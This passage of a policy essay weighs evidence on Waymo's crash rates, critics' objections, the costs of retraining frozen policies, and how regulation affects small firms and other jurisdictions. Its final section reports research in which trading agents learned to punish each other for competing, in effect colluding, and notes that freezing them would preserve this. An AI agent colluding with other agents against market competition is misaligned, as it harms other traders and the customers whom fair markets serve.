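An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller but still large advantage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each report of a driverless crash and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Human drivers don't report many of these crashes, so the true gap may be wider.

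IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is much larger, at 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different kinds of crash and different years, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable may also have affected the IIHS result.

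Two other kinds of evidence avoid some of these problems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage figures from the companies. Its results point the same way as Waymo's, but they can't show how often cars crash.

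### What critics say about the comparison

The most important gap in the evidence is about deaths. In Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Americans drive about 80 million miles per death, which makes Waymo's raw rate higher. But at the American rate, there would be a 47% chance of two or more deaths over that distance, so we can infer almost nothing from two. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has estimated that doing so will take one to two billion miles. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach one billion around 2030.

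Other objections concern where the cars drive. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan notes that they have mostly used city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour (56 km/h) or less. They made no driverless passenger trips on freeways during the IIHS study, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways. The cars have also driven little in snow. These are good reasons not to extend the results to new conditions, but they don't undermine the results for city streets.

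The injury figures might also look better because robotaxis are often empty. Koopman expects robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, because they carry no driver and are empty half the time. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which airbags deployed fell by 82%, the same as crashes with injuries, so empty seats probably explain little of the drop in injury crashes.

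A recent report from Hunter College in New York put Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. In *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, Miller (2026) objects that a single crash in San Francisco makes up a third of the statistical case. A speeding Tesla hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo. If the rate is based on three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

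The most important objection for limits on learning is that Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software. Koopman suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies correctly that smaller samples would weaken the statistics, but the total can hide a bad version. Its cars drive roughly 16 million miles and have about 11 injury crashes a month. If an update doubled the crashes for one month, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%, but 22 crashes in a month would be hard to attribute to chance. Waymo can therefore publish results by month or by version as well as its long-run total.

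Crash counts also omit some problems, such as cars that drive past school buses or block emergency vehicles. More driving could cancel some of the benefit too. On Waymo's figures, injury crashes fall if more than about 18% of its miles replace miles people would have driven. For all police-reportable crashes, the threshold is about 32% on the IIHS rates. Streetsblog cites a finding that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars, which makes the threshold harder to meet.

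The evidence is strong that these driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on city streets in fair weather. That weighs heavily against keeping them off those streets. But the cars ran tested software releases in a restricted set of places, with remote assistance, so the evidence gives no reason to let them learn or explore while on the road. It also compares driverless cars with human drivers, so it can't show that learned control is safer than hand-written control with the same sensors.

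Even if driverless cars are safer on average than human drivers, one reason to hold them to a stricter standard is that a single software fault can affect many cars at once. A person who misunderstands the rule about school buses endangers children along one route, but when Waymo's software had that fault, it was present in thousands of cars.

### Frozen policies in a changing world

A frozen policy becomes outdated as markets and roads change, but retraining can limit the cost. Suppose that for each day a trading policy ages, it costs the firm d dollars more per day, and that testing a new version costs c dollars. If the firm replaces the policy every τ days, the average daily cost is

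dτ/2 + c/τ

which is lowest when τ = √(2c/d). With d = $100 and c = $20,000, the firm should retrain every 20 days, at an average cost of $2,000 a day. If the market changes four times as fast, the best interval is 10 days and the cost doubles to $4,000. Cutting the cost of each test to a quarter would bring it back to $2,000. Cheaper tests can therefore make up for a good deal of the speed that a firm gives up by not learning live.

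The formula assumes gradual change. If a strategy stops working overnight, the firm can trade in smaller amounts or stop trading until it has a new version. This loses some profit, but the loss falls mostly on the firm itself. The objection is stronger for market makers, because other traders depend on them most during such a shock.

Sudden changes on the road are often rare events, so a car has few examples to learn from. The New Republic reports that Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio after one of its cars was swept onto a flooded road. A car that learned while driving would have had only that one flood to learn from. Suspending the service protected passengers immediately, and engineers could then simulate many floods before the cars returned.

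### Large firms and other countries

Strict rules can favour large firms because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a firm that earns $10 million and 0.2% for one that earns $1 billion. The United States has fewer than 4,000 robotaxis, and Waymo operates about 3,000 of them, so a rule requiring a long driving record could shut out its rivals.

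How far this happens depends on what the rule measures. Proving a fleet's safety takes hundreds of millions of miles if the measure is deaths, but far fewer if it is injury crashes, which are much more frequent. Over two million miles, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 7.5 injury crashes, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about 1.3. A newcomer that safe would therefore have an 85% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it injures fewer people than human drivers do. A hundred cars could cover that distance in about five months. A regulator could admit small fleets based on injury data and wait for evidence about deaths as the fleets grow. It would need mileage data from every company, but only Waymo publishes this at present. The IIHS wants a national reporting system.

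Developers can also take their business to places with looser rules. Chinese cities have offered pilot zones and licences that helped robotaxi companies grow quickly. But a car must follow the rules of the city it drives in, wherever its developer trained it, so a strict city protects its streets even if it loses the service. Trading moves more easily. An exchange can apply its limits to all firms that send it orders, wherever they are based, but it can't stop them from trading on another exchange. Limits on trading agents therefore work best when the main exchanges for an asset adopt similar ones.

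### Harm that freezing preserves

A frozen policy keeps whatever it has already learned. Two firms could release agents that had learned to punish each other for competing, as Dou, Goldstein and Ji's agents did, and the agents would keep colluding without any further learning.

If agents hold back because of unlucky losses instead, a ban on live exploration could prolong that bias. A firm could correct the bias in a simulator, but it has little reason to look for it while profits are good. Its tests also may not include its rivals' agents.

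Human traders may limit the damage. Goldstein expects them to remain in the market because they have information that the agents lack. If they trade aggressively on it, the agents will earn less by holding back. He and his colleagues are still studying how the two groups interact, so a regulator can't rely on this effect yet.
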